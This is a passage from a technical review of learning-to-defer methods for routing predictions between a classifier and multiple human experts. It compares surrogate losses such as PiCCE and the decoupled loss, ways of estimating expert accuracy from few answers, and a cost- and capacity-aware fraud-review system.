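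Montreuil and colleagues look instead at how the loss changes the scores during training. On each example, the loss pushes down every action's score by that action's share times one plus the number of correct experts. It also pushes up the scores of the true class and each correct expert by one unit. Suppose all scores start equal in the two-class example and every expert is right. The net push towards the true class is then 1/3 with one expert and 1/6 with four copies of that expert. Examples that many experts get right also carry more weight in training, although the classifier is needed least there.

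When Liu and colleagues increased the number of their dog specialists from 4 to 20 on ImageNet, the system's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with cross-entropy and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-versus-all. In these runs, each specialist was right on 88% of photographs of its own five breeds and 75% of photographs of other dogs. The added specialists increased the number of breeds covered from 20 to 100. A perfect router would gain up to 13 points of accuracy on the 80 newly covered breeds, which make up 8% of the images, so the system's error should have fallen by up to one percentage point. The cross-entropy system deferred about 11% of images throughout, close to the 12% that show dogs, but its classifier became less accurate as specialists were added.

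Flattening doesn't explain the much larger rise with one-versus-all, because the optimal estimates under that loss are η_k and α_j themselves, with no common divisor. A more likely cause is that all the yes-or-no questions share one network and each new expert adds another question at full weight. Whether a simulated specialist gets a particular photograph right is partly random, so training keeps adjusting the shared features to fit questions whose answers carry little information about the classes. Liu and colleagues' experiments don't isolate this cause.

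### PiCCE rewards only one correct expert

Liu and colleagues' solution is PiCCE, short for "Pick the Confident and Correct Expert". The cross-entropy version has the loss

−log q_y − log d_{j*}

where j* is the expert with the highest current score among those who are right on the example. If no expert is right, the second term disappears.

PiCCE picks the highest-scoring expert from among the correct ones, which keeps its loss from jumping. At the point where one correct expert overtakes another, their scores are equal, so the loss is the same whichever is picked. A simpler loss would pick the highest-scoring expert overall and include the second term only if that expert was right. That loss would jump whenever a wrong expert overtook a right one, which makes gradient descent unreliable.

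PiCCE's optimal class shares are η_k / (1 + V), where V is the probability that at least one expert is right. Since V is at most 1, the divisor can't exceed 2, however large the pool. For a dog photograph and 20 specialists, the additive loss divides by at least 16. A breed with probability 0.4 therefore gets a share of at most 2.5% under the additive loss but at least 20% under PiCCE.

The table shows how system error changed, in percent, as Liu and colleagues added experts.

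| Dataset | Experts | Cross-entropy | PiCCE, cross-entropy version | One-versus-all | PiCCE, one-versus-all version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, dog specialists | 4 to 20 | 42.7 to 48.0 | 42.1 to 41.3 | 45.8 to 66.6 | 42.4 to 42.3 |
| CIFAR-100, animal specialists | 4 to 20 | 18.5 to 21.1 | 18.3 to 18.1 | 19.5 to 22.9 | 19.1 to 18.6 |
| MiceBone | 2 to 8 | 15.2 to 16.7 | 15.2 to 13.4 | 14.9 to 16.7 | 14.1 to 13.0 |
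| Chaoyang | 2 to 8 | 1.3 to 3.4 | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.5 to 1.0 |

The best evidence about people comes from MiceBone, a dataset of 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres in three classes, whose eight experts are all professional annotators. Adding annotators lowered the error with PiCCE but raised it with the older losses. In Chaoyang, a dataset of colon tissue images, only the first two experts are real pathologists, and Liu and colleagues simulated the others with the same settings. With just the two pathologists, PiCCE's advantage was at most 0.1 percentage points.

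PiCCE doesn't always prevent the decline. On Chaoyang, the error of its cross-entropy version rose from 1.2% to 2.0%. On ImageNet, when the specialties overlapped, it rose from 41.2% to 42.1%, although the error of ordinary cross-entropy rose more, from 41.6% to 46.4%.

### When PiCCE prefers the wrong expert

Liu and colleagues prove that PiCCE is Bayes-consistent if the pool of experts meets two conditions. Each input must have a single best expert, and adding that expert to any group of the others must do more than adding a different expert would to raise the chance that someone in the group is right.

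The condition holds, for example, if experts' errors are independent within each class, and the best expert is at least as accurate as every other expert on all classes and strictly better on one. If errors are independent, it also holds for the dog specialists with separate specialties, because any two of them differ in accuracy only on their own breeds, and all the other specialists are equally accurate on those breeds. Liu and colleagues point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

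It can fail when two specialists complement each other. The following example isn't from their paper. Suppose four classes have probabilities 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125, and three experts are each always right on two classes and always wrong on the others:

- A is right on classes 1 and 2, so its utility is 0.50.
- B is right on classes 3 and 4, so its utility is also 0.50.
- C is right on classes 1 and 3, so its utility is 0.75.

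The system should defer to C. But if A is already in the group, adding B makes it certain that someone is right, while adding C raises the chance to only 87.5%, so the condition fails.

PiCCE credits each training example to the highest-ranked expert who is right. If C ranks first, C gets credit for classes 1 and 3, leaving class 2 for A and class 4 for B. If A and B rank above C, they get all the credit. In both cases V = 1, so the experts' optimal shares add up to one half and are proportional to their credit. The class part of the loss is the same for both rankings.

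| Ranking | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C | Lowest expert part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C first | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.429 |
| A and B first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.386 |

The logarithmic loss is lower when A and B rank first, because two experts can then account for every example, whereas ranking C first requires three. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, A and B would each get a share of 25%, the two most likely classes 18.75% each, and C almost nothing. The system would then defer to A or B and be right half the time, although C would be right three-quarters of the time. The additive loss doesn't have this problem because its optimal shares follow the utilities and put C first.

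The one-versus-all version of PiCCE correctly ranks C first in this example. But if the class probabilities change to 0.35, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.15, it also prefers A and B to C, even though C is still right 70% of the time. The expert part is then 1.386 for A and B and 1.456 for C.

### How training can starve a rare specialist

Montreuil and colleagues identify a problem, which they call starvation, that can arise even when PiCCE's condition holds. If two experts are right on an example, PiCCE rewards only the one with the higher score and treats the other like a wrong answer. Suppose a generalist has a share of 0.30 and a specialist has 0.20. Gradient descent raises the generalist's score in proportion to 1 − 2 × 0.30 = 0.40 and lowers the specialist's in proportion to 2 × 0.20 = 0.40. The generalist is therefore even more likely to have the higher score the next time both are right.

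They tested it on artificial data with two classes, two experts and linear models. On 85% of inputs, the best classifier is right 90% of the time and neither expert is worth consulting. On the other 15%, the classifier and the generalist are each right 60% of the time, and the specialist is right 75% of the time. Both experts are right on 55% of these rare inputs, only the specialist on 20%, and only the generalist on 5%. The generalist is therefore also right on most of the inputs that the specialist gets right.

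On rare inputs that both experts got right, the PiCCE system chose the specialist with probability 0, while a system trained with Montreuil and colleagues' loss chose it with probability 0.994. PiCCE's accuracy was 84.3%, below the 85.5% that the best classifier could reach without experts. Their loss reached 87.5%, but so did one-versus-all and asymmetric softmax. The test therefore shows a weakness in PiCCE, but it doesn't show that a new loss is necessary.

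With only two experts, PiCCE's condition requires only that the specialist be more accurate than the generalist, so it holds on the rare inputs. Repeating the calculation from the previous example gives an expert part of the loss of 0.836 with the specialist first and 1.099 with the generalist first. The right ranking therefore has the lowest loss, but training gets stuck at the wrong one. At the best shares for the wrong ranking, the generalist's share is three times the specialist's, so no small change in the scores can reverse the order. The generalist is also right more often over the whole dataset, so it will probably rank first early in training.

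### The decoupled loss

Montreuil and colleagues avoid the competition between actions by estimating the class probabilities and expert utilities separately. Let p_k be a softmax over the K classes alone, u_j the estimated probability that expert j is right, and t_j = 1 if the expert is right and 0 otherwise. Their decoupled loss is

−log p_y − (λ/J) · Σ_j [t_j · log u_j + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j)]

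where λ is the total weight on the experts. At the optimum, p_k equals η_k and u_j equals α_j. With one expert and λ = 1, this is the hybrid loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for correcting the threshold.

Each class score changes in proportion to p_k minus 1 for the true class, or p_k for the other classes, regardless of how many experts are right. Every correct expert's score goes up, even if another expert has a higher one. Copying the whole pool of experts leaves the loss unchanged if the copies have the same estimates, because the loss averages over experts. The class and expert scores can still come from a shared network, so learning to predict whether each expert is right can influence the features that the classifier uses.

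If the decoupled loss is within ε of its minimum, the system's error is within

max{√2, √(2J/λ)} · √ε

of its own minimum. When λ is at least J, the coefficient is √2 for any number of experts. With a fixed λ, it eventually grows with the square root of J. In their CIFAR-10 test, Montreuil and colleagues used λ = 1/2, which gives a coefficient of about 11.3 for 32 experts. The bound doesn't tell developers which λ will work best.

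That test used 8, 16 or 32 experts with no specialties. The best expert is right on 70% of images, and each further expert is one percentage point less accurate than the one before. An expert is right only when all the better ones are, so only the best is worth consulting, and only on images where the classifier's chance of being right is below 70%.

| Loss | System accuracy, 8 experts | System accuracy, 32 experts | Classifier accuracy, 32 experts | Coverage, 32 experts |
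|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 91.8% | 91.9% | 90.8% | 95.7% |
| No deferral | 91.0% | 90.8% | 90.8% | 100% |
| One-versus-all | 90.1% | 88.0% | 84.4% | 79.8% |
| PiCCE, cross-entropy version | 85.8% | 85.9% | 88.0% | 63.6% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 48.4% |
| Additive cross-entropy | 81.5% | 71.2% | 87.2% | 30.5% |
| 2025 joint loss, linear version | 70.3% | 70.3% | 10.5% | 0% |

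The decoupled loss is the only one that improves on a classifier with no experts. Part of its advantage may come from tuning, since Montreuil and colleagues chose λ on validation data. Additive cross-entropy has low accuracy mainly because it defers too often. When its classifier labels every image itself, it is still right on 87.2% of them.

On Covertype, where the task is to predict forest type from map data, the experts were five pretrained models. The decoupled system was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% for a classifier trained alone. But the decoupled system's own classifier reached 94.1% when it answered every input. Learning about the experts seems to have improved the classifier, but deferring to them lowered the system's accuracy.

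An experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, used pools of 8, 16 and 32 specialists, with the larger pools made by duplicating the smallest. The decoupled loss beat additive cross-entropy in all 36 comparisons across three pool sizes, three network designs and four random seeds. Its lowest average accuracy was 95.4%, while the highest for additive cross-entropy was 93.5%. The advantage was still 2.2 to 2.5 percentage points when the classes and experts had separate networks, so shared features can't explain it, and the cause is probably competition within the shared softmax.

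The decoupled loss also seems to avoid the problem that Narasimhan and colleagues found when consulting an expert carries a penalty. In Montreuil and colleagues' test, the classifier's accuracy stayed between 91.5% and 92.0% as the penalty for using experts rose.

### Why the two papers rank PiCCE and one-versus-all differently

In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet test, PiCCE has far higher system accuracy than one-versus-all. In Montreuil and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, one-versus-all has the higher system accuracy, by 2.1 to 4.3 points. The classifier itself is more accurate with PiCCE in both tests. Which method gives better final answers depends largely on which mistakes do the most harm with each pool of experts.

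Unnecessary deferral increases error with the CIFAR-10 pool, because every expert is much less accurate than the classifier. With 32 experts, PiCCE defers 36.4% of images. Even the best expert is wrong on 30% of them, so deferred images account for at least 10.9 of PiCCE's 14.1 percentage points of error. One-versus-all defers 20.2% of images, which account for at least 6.1 of its 12.0 points. PiCCE has the higher error because it defers too much, even though its classifier is better.

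Routing is much easier with the ImageNet pool because the experts are useful on dogs and almost useless on everything else, and a network can usually detect whether a photograph shows a dog. Most images don't, so the classifier's accuracy largely determines the result. One-versus-all also requires 1,000 binary class decisions there, compared with ten on CIFAR-10.

The ImageNet test could hardly reveal starvation because its dog specialists are so similar. If a system with 20 specialists sent every dog to the same one, it would lose at most 13 percentage points on 95 breeds, or about 1.2 overall. In Montreuil and colleagues' rare-specialist test, by contrast, choosing the generalist loses the entire benefit of deferring.

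Results with human experts vary too. On MiceBone with eight annotators, the error of both versions of PiCCE was more than three points lower than that of one-versus-all. Montreuil and colleagues also used human labels of CIFAR-10 images, with 5 to 20 annotators and a frozen pretrained network. In the runs on one fixed sample of those labels, PiCCE and one-versus-all differed by at most 0.4 points, and the decoupled loss was slightly ahead of both at 96.2%.

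PiCCE is therefore a poor choice for a hospital whose rare-disease specialist is usually right when a generalist is right too. One-versus-all is safer in that case but risky with hundreds of classes and a large pool of experts. The decoupled loss did well on both the rare-specialist and the CIFAR-10 tests, but Montreuil and colleagues tried it on problems with at most 16 classes, so it hasn't been tested under conditions like those in which one-versus-all failed on ImageNet.

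## Learning each expert's strengths from few answers

The decoupled, additive and one-versus-all losses each have a term for every expert on every training example, so developers need to know whether each expert was right on each example. If 20 radiologists each read 10,000 training films at two minutes per film, the reading takes about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, call this requirement a severe limitation, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* leaves training without expert answers to future work.

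Hospital records often contain only one reading per film. Alves and colleagues train a model of a whole team on this kind of data. Such records can mislead if the department assigned films by difficulty. Suppose a senior radiologist is right on 70% of hard fractures and 95% of easy ones, and a junior on 50% and 85%. If the senior reads all the hard films and the junior all the easy ones, the senior's recorded accuracy is 70% and the junior's is 85%, although the senior is better at both. Reweighting can't correct this, because the records contain no junior readings of hard films. Developers can avoid the problem by giving every expert a known chance of reading each training film.

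### Budgeted deferral

DeSalvo and colleagues use random assignment to reduce the number of expert answers needed for two-stage training. The true classes are already known, and the frozen classifier counts as one of the n experts. Training starts with a large set of candidate routers. For each training example x, the algorithm does the following:

1. It chooses one expert k at random, each with probability 1/n.
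2. It computes expert k's term in the surrogate loss, ℓ(r, x, k), for every surviving router r. The query probability p is the largest of these values minus the smallest.
3. It asks expert k with probability p, and otherwise moves on to the next example.
4. If it asks, it stores the result with weight n/p.
5. It picks the router with the lowest weighted loss so far, and discards any router whose loss exceeds the lowest by more than a set tolerance. The tolerance shrinks as examples accumulate.

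Suppose there are three experts, and the surviving routers' loss terms for expert 2 on some film range from 0.15 to 0.40. Then p = 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25, so expert 2 reads such a film one time in 12 (1/3 × 0.25), and each reading counts 12 times. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss computed from all the answers. If the surviving routers agree about expert 2 on a film, p is close to zero, because the answer would hardly help to choose between them.

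DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected number of queries over T examples is at most

4θK · (E*·T + O((n + 1) · √(T · log(|R|T/δ))))

Here |R| is the number of candidate routers and E* is the lowest average surrogate loss among them. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much routers with nearly the same loss can differ on individual inputs. The slope asymmetry K measures how much the apparent difference between two routers can change depending on which experts are right. If E* is zero, the number of queries grows roughly with √T, whereas standard training makes nT queries. DeSalvo and colleagues also prove a logarithmic bound for that case.

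The proof assumes that at least one expert is right on every example. If all of them are wrong, every term in the loss disappears, so the example doesn't help choose between routers and K has no finite value. One perfect specialist per class satisfies this assumption, but real experts may not. If radiologists A and B from the first section make independent errors, they both misread the same 3% of fractures. DeSalvo and colleagues suggest adding more varied experts, but the bound grows with n.

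The other condition for large savings, a small E*, is hard to meet when specialists guess outside their classes. With two classes, a specialist guessing outside its class is still right half the time, so even if the router identifies the class with certainty, the logistic loss can't fall below −log(2/3) − ½ · log(1/3), or about 0.95 before rescaling. The term E*·T therefore remains, and the √T rate doesn't apply. Since the algorithm never makes more than T queries, the bound is informative only if 4θK·E* is below 1.

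### How much of the saving comes from asking one expert

DeSalvo and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets. Each dataset had one expert per class, who was always right on that class and guessed uniformly at random on the others. The candidate routers were 2,048 or 4,096 logistic regression models, each trained on 30 to 500 examples. The comparison method queried every expert on every example. Both methods reached similar accuracy over five trials, with more variation on Letter, the dataset with 26 classes.

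The paper describes the savings inconsistently. Its introduction describes a cut in queries "to below 40%", while its results section describes a "reduction" of 35–40% on two-class datasets and an "even larger" one, "consistently below 30%", on the others. These percentages must be the share of queries that remains, because with two experts and at most one query per example, the reduction is at least 50%.

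| Experts | Datasets | Most queries that can remain | Reported share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 50% | 35–40% |
| 3 | 2 | 33.3% | Below 30% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | Below 30% |
| 26 | 1 | 3.8% | Below 30% |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from the limit of one query per example. For every 100 examples with two experts, the standard method makes 200 queries and the budgeted method makes 70 to 80. The limit removes 100 queries, and the disagreement rule removes another 20 to 30. With 26 experts, the limit alone removes 25 of every 26 queries. DeSalvo and colleagues compare their method only with querying every expert, but a comparison with querying one random expert per example would also be useful.

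The disagreement rule may also be slow to take effect with many experts. In the theorem, the tolerance for discarding routers is proportional to n + 1, where n is the number of experts. With 26 experts, 2,048 routers and δ = 0.05, the tolerance stays above 1, the full range of the loss, for about the first 256,000 examples, and Letter has only 20,000. The guarantee on the router's final loss contains the same factor, so its margin is nine times as wide with 26 experts as with two.

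The choice of experts also makes the task easier than it would be in a hospital. With one specialist per class, the best expert is the specialist on the most likely class, so a router can learn almost everything it needs from the true classes, which are already available here. The experiment shows that training can tolerate many missing expert answers, but it doesn't establish how many a router needs when experts' strengths are irregular or overlap.

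### Filling in the missing answers

Developers can also train a model to predict the answers that experts never gave. Mozannar and Sontag tried this with their simulated average annotator. Its answers come from CIFAR-10H, a set of crowdworkers' labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They used half of these images, with the annotator's answers, for training and the other half for testing. The 50,000 ordinary CIFAR-10 training images had true classes but no expert answers.

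They first trained a network on the 5,000 answered images to predict whether the annotator would be wrong. They then trained the deferral system on all 55,000 images, using the network's predictions for the 50,000 without answers. Under zero-one cost, this training doesn't require predicting which wrong answer the annotator would give.

They compared this with two alternatives over ten random splits. One was two-step training, which first fitted the system to the 50,000 images and then used the 5,000 answers to teach it when to defer. The other was the usual method of estimating confidences separately and comparing them.

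| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier accuracy on images it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed answers | 96.29% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Two-step training | 96.03% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Comparing confidences | 95.09% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The annotator alone was right 95.22% of the time, so the confidence method did slightly worse than sending every image to the annotator. Imputation sent the annotator only half of the images and did about one point better than the annotator alone. However, it beat two-step training by 0.26 points, about one standard deviation between splits. Most of its advantage over the confidence method therefore seems to come from the training loss that both Mozannar and Sontag systems share, rather than from the imputed answers.

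Careful annotators make few errors for an imputation model to learn from. At 95.22% accuracy, 5,000 answers contain about 240 errors, or 24 per class. A specialist who guesses on half the classes makes far more errors, in a simpler pattern. In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) used a similar method with simulated experts and real radiologists. They found that the combined system needed only a small number of answers per class to outperform both the model and the human expert.

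### Choosing which answers to buy

Developers can ask an expert about the inputs that would reveal most about that expert, rather than collecting answers at random. An obvious scheme is to ask wherever the routers that fit the answers so far disagree, but Charusaie and colleagues show that it can stall if more than one classifier–router pair is perfect. On an input that both the classifier and the expert get right, one router may defer and another may not, and the expert's answer can't rule out either one.

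Their alternative, Disagreement on Disagreements, starts with a family of rules that might describe when the expert is wrong. It queries the expert on inputs where the rules disagree, discards every rule that contradicts an answer, and repeats with the rest. One of the remaining rules then predicts whether the expert would be right on new examples, and developers train the classifier and router on those examples and predictions.

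Choosing which inputs to ask an expert about can save many answers. Suppose the expert is right on every input below some threshold between 0 and 1, and wrong on every input above it. Each question about the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, so ten answers locate the threshold to within 0.001. Charusaie and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of answers needed for a system error of ε grows roughly with log(1/ε), while their bound for random sampling grows roughly with 1/ε².

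Part of that difference comes from two assumptions that the active scheme needs and the bound for random sampling doesn't. Some rule in the family must predict the expert's errors perfectly, and some classifier–router pair must make no errors. With a perfect rule in the family, random sampling would also need only about 1/ε answers, apart from logarithmic factors. A specialist who guesses outside the specialty violates the first assumption, because a lucky guess would contradict the rule that best describes that specialist and so eliminate it. A practical version would have to lower a contradicted rule's score instead of discarding the rule.

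Charusaie and colleagues tested the scheme on artificial data with a single feature, where the expert was right below 0.3 and wrong above it. The scheme needed fewer expert answers than random sampling to reach a similar error. They also experimented on CIFAR-10, with randomly chosen answers and an expert who was perfect on five classes. When answers were scarce, training the classifier and router separately beat joint training, even when joint training started from a classifier trained on all the images. On CIFAR-10H, by contrast, two-step training beat separate models. The experiments used different networks and experts, so they don't establish which approach is better when answers are scarce.

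### Class accuracies and accuracy on each input

If an expert's accuracy depends only on the class, developers need to estimate just one accuracy per class, because the expert utility α_j(x) is the average of these accuracies weighted by the class posterior.

An accuracy a estimated from N answers has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/N). With 60 answers and a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points. If every class accuracy is within 10 points of its true value and the posterior is correct, α_j(x) is also within 10 points of its true value. With ten classes, collecting 60 answers per class from each of 20 radiologists takes 12,000 readings, instead of the 200,000 in the earlier example.

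Because a hospital knows the true class of each film, it can choose 60 films of each class. If it chose films at random and 5% of them showed fractures, each radiologist would have to read about 1,200 to see 60 fractures.

Strong specialisation takes far fewer answers to detect. Suppose one radiologist is right on 95% of fractures and another on 40%, and each reads ten. The weaker one will do at least as well as the stronger one only about 0.2% of the time. If their accuracies were 90% and 85%, 300 answers from each would barely be enough to tell them apart, but choosing the weaker one would lower accuracy on that class by at most five percentage points.

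The same answers also provide the full confusion matrix, which is needed when errors have different costs, but rare errors are hard to measure. If a radiologist calls 2% of fractures "clear", a sample of 60 fractures contains no such error about 30% of the time. The hospital would then estimate the risk of its most serious mistake as zero. Adding a small assumed count to every possible error keeps the estimate above zero.

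A single accuracy figure per class is too coarse when an expert's skill varies within the class. Suppose half of all fractures are displaced and half are hairline. Radiologist E is right on every displaced fracture and wrong on every hairline one, while F is right on 60% of each. Their accuracies on fractures are 50% and 60%, so a router that uses only these figures sends every fracture to F and gets 60% right. If the router can tell the type from the X-ray, it can send displaced fractures to E and hairline ones to F and get 80% right.

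A confusion matrix can also overstate experts' reliability on the inputs that a system is most likely to defer. In Mozannar and Sontag's imputation experiment, the reported accuracies and coverage imply that the annotator was right on about 93% of deferred images, compared with 95% of all images. Images that were hard for the classifier were apparently somewhat harder for people too, although a larger share of difficult classes, such as cats, among the deferred images could explain part of the gap.

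Estimating an expert's accuracy for each input takes more data than estimating it for each class. With ten classes, 60 answers per class would mean 600 answers per expert. If each class had five types of case, 60 answers per type would mean 3,000. A linear model on 512 image features has 513 values to fit per expert, compared with ten class accuracies. A network can reduce the number of answers needed from each expert by learning from similar cases and from other experts.

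Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning to Defer to a Population*. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 groups, which the system had to predict. Each simulated expert was always right on three of the five original classes in each of four groups. The system had 100 past answers from the expert, about five per group and one per original class. One version averaged these answers into a single description of the expert. A more accurate version used attention to give more weight to past images that resemble the current one. So few answers can be enough because the network has already learned, from training on other experts, which kinds of images go together.

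### Experts who weren't there during training

A standard router has one output per expert, so adding an expert means retraining it. Tailor and colleagues instead give the router a description of the available expert, computed from that expert's past answers. They used 50 past answers for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs and 140 for skin lesions. A new radiologist could provide such answers by reading old films with known diagnoses before their first shift.

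They trained on ten simulated experts, then replaced five with new ones and tested with one randomly chosen expert at a time. Using the expert's past answers worked better than training on the average expert, but the advantage shrank as the experts' strengths became more alike. In a smaller test with experts whose accuracy ranged from 1% to 95%, the system trained on the average expert deferred too often to the worst expert and too rarely to the best. Without past answers, the new system handled nearly 99% of inputs itself, which is cautious but makes little use of a good expert.

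This approach assumes that new experts come from the same population as the experts used in training. A hospital that trained its system only on answers from lung and bone specialists has little basis for interpreting a heart specialist's 50 answers.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) reduces the data needed for training as well. One network learns from a few answers per expert to predict when each expert will be right, and its predictions stand in for the missing answers. The ten simulated experts were each perfect on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and always wrong on the other two. With 100 answers per expert, the system reached about 89% accuracy, close to its accuracy with all of their answers. Its classifier, which was deliberately small, reached 76.3% alone.

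The results were much worse when each expert was perfect on only two classes. All four versions of the system were then less accurate than the classifier alone, by 0.9 to 12.3 percentage points. If the classifier's errors were spread evenly over the classes, perfect routing would have raised accuracy by nearly five points. Ramgolam and colleagues recommend the eight-class setting because deferring to weak experts is rarely worthwhile, but real specialists may well resemble the two-class ones. The method also needs a clean initial sample, in which each expert is consistently right or consistently wrong on similar inputs. It imputes wrong answers at random, so they can't show which mistakes an expert tends to make.

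### Experts who change

Experts' accuracy can change with training, fatigue or a new scanner. A hospital can track these changes by estimating each expert's accuracy on each class from recent answers only. If a radiologist receives five fracture films a week, an estimate based on the last 60 answers covers 12 weeks, so it lags by about six weeks. If the router stops sending that radiologist fractures, the hospital gets no new answers and can't notice an improvement.

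*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* describes a system that sometimes chooses an action at random to learn more about the experts. In each round, it usually takes the highest-scoring action, which is either giving one of its own answers or deferring to an available expert. It then learns only whether that action was right, and weights this feedback by the inverse of the probability of choosing the action. In the version with the most general guarantee, the chance of a random choice falls from 10% in round 1,000 to 1% in round 1,000,000. A hospital using this system would occasionally send a patient's film to someone who is probably the wrong reader, or accept a random diagnosis. Restricting the random choices to competent experts would be safer, but the system would learn less.

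Regret is the system's total cost minus that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Over T rounds, expected regret is guaranteed to grow no faster than T^(2/3), so average regret per round approaches zero. The proof assumes linear scores and a single strategy that minimises the surrogate loss in every round. Experts may change, but the input must then include whatever predicts the change, such as the date.

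One experiment used 100,000 news articles in four classes and three experts who each knew two classes and guessed on the others. The first expert switched from knowing classes 1 and 2 to knowing classes 3 and 4, and the other two also changed specialties. Which experts were available also varied. The system kept choosing experts who were usually right, and its accuracy rose during the change. It adapted because it kept updating its scores, but the theory doesn't fully explain this success. Adding the date to a linear score raises or lowers an expert's score equally for every article, so no fixed linear strategy can represent an expert who swaps one pair of classes for another.

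A new expert creates a similar problem, because a system that starts with a poor estimate of that expert may never ask them again. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies this for numerical predictions, where the system learns to correct each expert's answers. For a new expert, the system starts with a correction learned from all experts and gradually develops an individual one. It favours asking experts whose corrected answers might still prove useful.

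## Unequal costs and limited expert time: the fraud-review study

The optimal rules described so far treat each case separately, so they don't account for how busy the experts are. If one radiologist reads every film best, the rules assign them all to that radiologist. Alves and colleagues built a system for teams whose members can each handle a limited number of cases, and tested it on fraud review, where a missed fraud costs much more than a false alarm.

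### How DeCCaF works

The system is called DeCCaF, short for "deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework". It has three parts:

- **A classifier** estimates the probability that an application is fraudulent.
- **A model of the team** estimates the probability that a particular analyst would be right about a particular application. Its inputs are the application and the analyst's identity.
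- **A solver** divides each batch of applications among the classifier and the analysts, so that the total of the estimated probabilities is as high as possible and every analyst gets the agreed number of cases.

Training weights each example by the cost of getting it wrong, for both the classifier and the team model. Each training example needs only one analyst's answer. Alves and colleagues use a single model for the whole team because a few thousand answers may be too few to train a reliable model of each analyst. The team model can learn shared patterns from everyone's answers and use the identity input to learn how individual analysts differ.

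The workload limits apply to each batch, such as a day's cases, because spare time next week doesn't help with today's applications. Only the solver uses these limits, so a bank can change analysts' schedules without retraining. A fixed penalty for consulting analysts, set during training, would be a poor substitute because it can't adjust to their shifts and days off.

The solver is useful because the best analyst for one application may be needed more on another. Suppose analysts A and B can each take one more case. A has a 90% chance of being right on either of two applications, while B has an 88% chance on the first and 60% on the second. A system that handles the applications in order gives the first to A and the second to B, for an expected 1.5 correct answers. Swapping the assignments raises this to 1.78. Finding the best assignment can take a very long time for large batches, but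 Alves and colleagues saw no significant improvement from running the solver for more than 60 seconds.

### The applications and the simulated analysts

The study uses one million synthetic bank account applications, modelled on anonymised real ones. Of the synthetic applications, 1.1% are fraudulent. A separate alert model, trained on the first three months, flags suspicious applications, and the deferral system handles only those. Alves and colleagues set the alert model to flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. At the 5% setting, it caught about 52% of frauds in the later months. The reported costs exclude frauds that the alert model missed.

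The dataset's target is to catch as many frauds as possible while wrongly rejecting 5% of legitimate applicants. It doesn't give error costs, so Alves and colleagues derived a cost ratio from the target. If a threshold t on the fraud probability is optimal, a false alarm must cost t/(1 − t) times as much as a missed fraud. They report a ratio of 0.057, although the threshold they give, 0.051, implies 0.054. At 0.057, one missed fraud costs as much as 17.5 false alarms. They also tested a ratio of 0.0114, at which a missed fraud costs as much as 88 false alarms, and a ratio of 0.285, at which it costs as much as 3.5.

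No suitable public dataset had several people's answers, so they simulated nine analysts. Each analyst's chance of error on an application is

P(false alarm) = σ(β₀ − αs) and P(miss) = σ(β₁ + αs)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and s is a weighted sum of the application's features and the alert model's score. The constants β₀ and β₁ set the analyst's general tendency to make each kind of error, and α controls how much the errors depend on the application. For example, with β₀ = −1 and β₁ = −1.5, an application with αs = 1 gives a 12% chance of a false alarm if it is legitimate and a 38% chance of a miss if it is fraudulent. With αs = −1 the chances are 50% and 8%. The same analyst is therefore trusting with some applications and suspicious of others. The weights differ between analysts, which gives the system something to exploit.

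Alves and colleagues generated a new team of analysts for each combination of alert rate and cost ratio, keeping the feature weights but changing the error rates. At the 5% alert rate, the analysts missed about 3% of frauds at the lowest cost ratio and about 49% at the highest. Results at different cost ratios therefore also come from different analysts.

For training, each alert from months 4 to 7 went to one randomly chosen analyst. This avoided the bias of assigning alerts by difficulty and produced about 2,900 answers per analyst. In one test setting, each analyst and the classifier received a tenth of the alerts. In four others, their shares varied randomly around a tenth. Combining these five settings with five random assignments of the training alerts gave 25 test variations per scenario.

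Alves and colleagues limited how many alerts the classifier could answer so that they could test how well the system distributes work among people. A real classifier could answer any number of alerts with very little compute.

### Results

The comparison system based on the one-versus-all loss trains a separate correctness model for each analyst, with the same cost weights. It sends each alert to the highest-scoring option, or to the next highest if the top option is an analyst with no time left. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, where a missed fraud costs 1.

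| Alert rate | Cost ratio | Reject all | Classifier only | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.40 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

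Alves and colleagues report an average cost reduction of 8.4% without naming the baseline. The rounded figures in the table give an average reduction of about 8.8% against one-versus-all and 12.6% against random assignment, so the baseline is probably one-versus-all. With a ratio of 0.057 and the 5% alert rate, DeCCaF saves the equivalent of 23 missed frauds per 10,000 alerts compared with one-versus-all, and 60 compared with random assignment.

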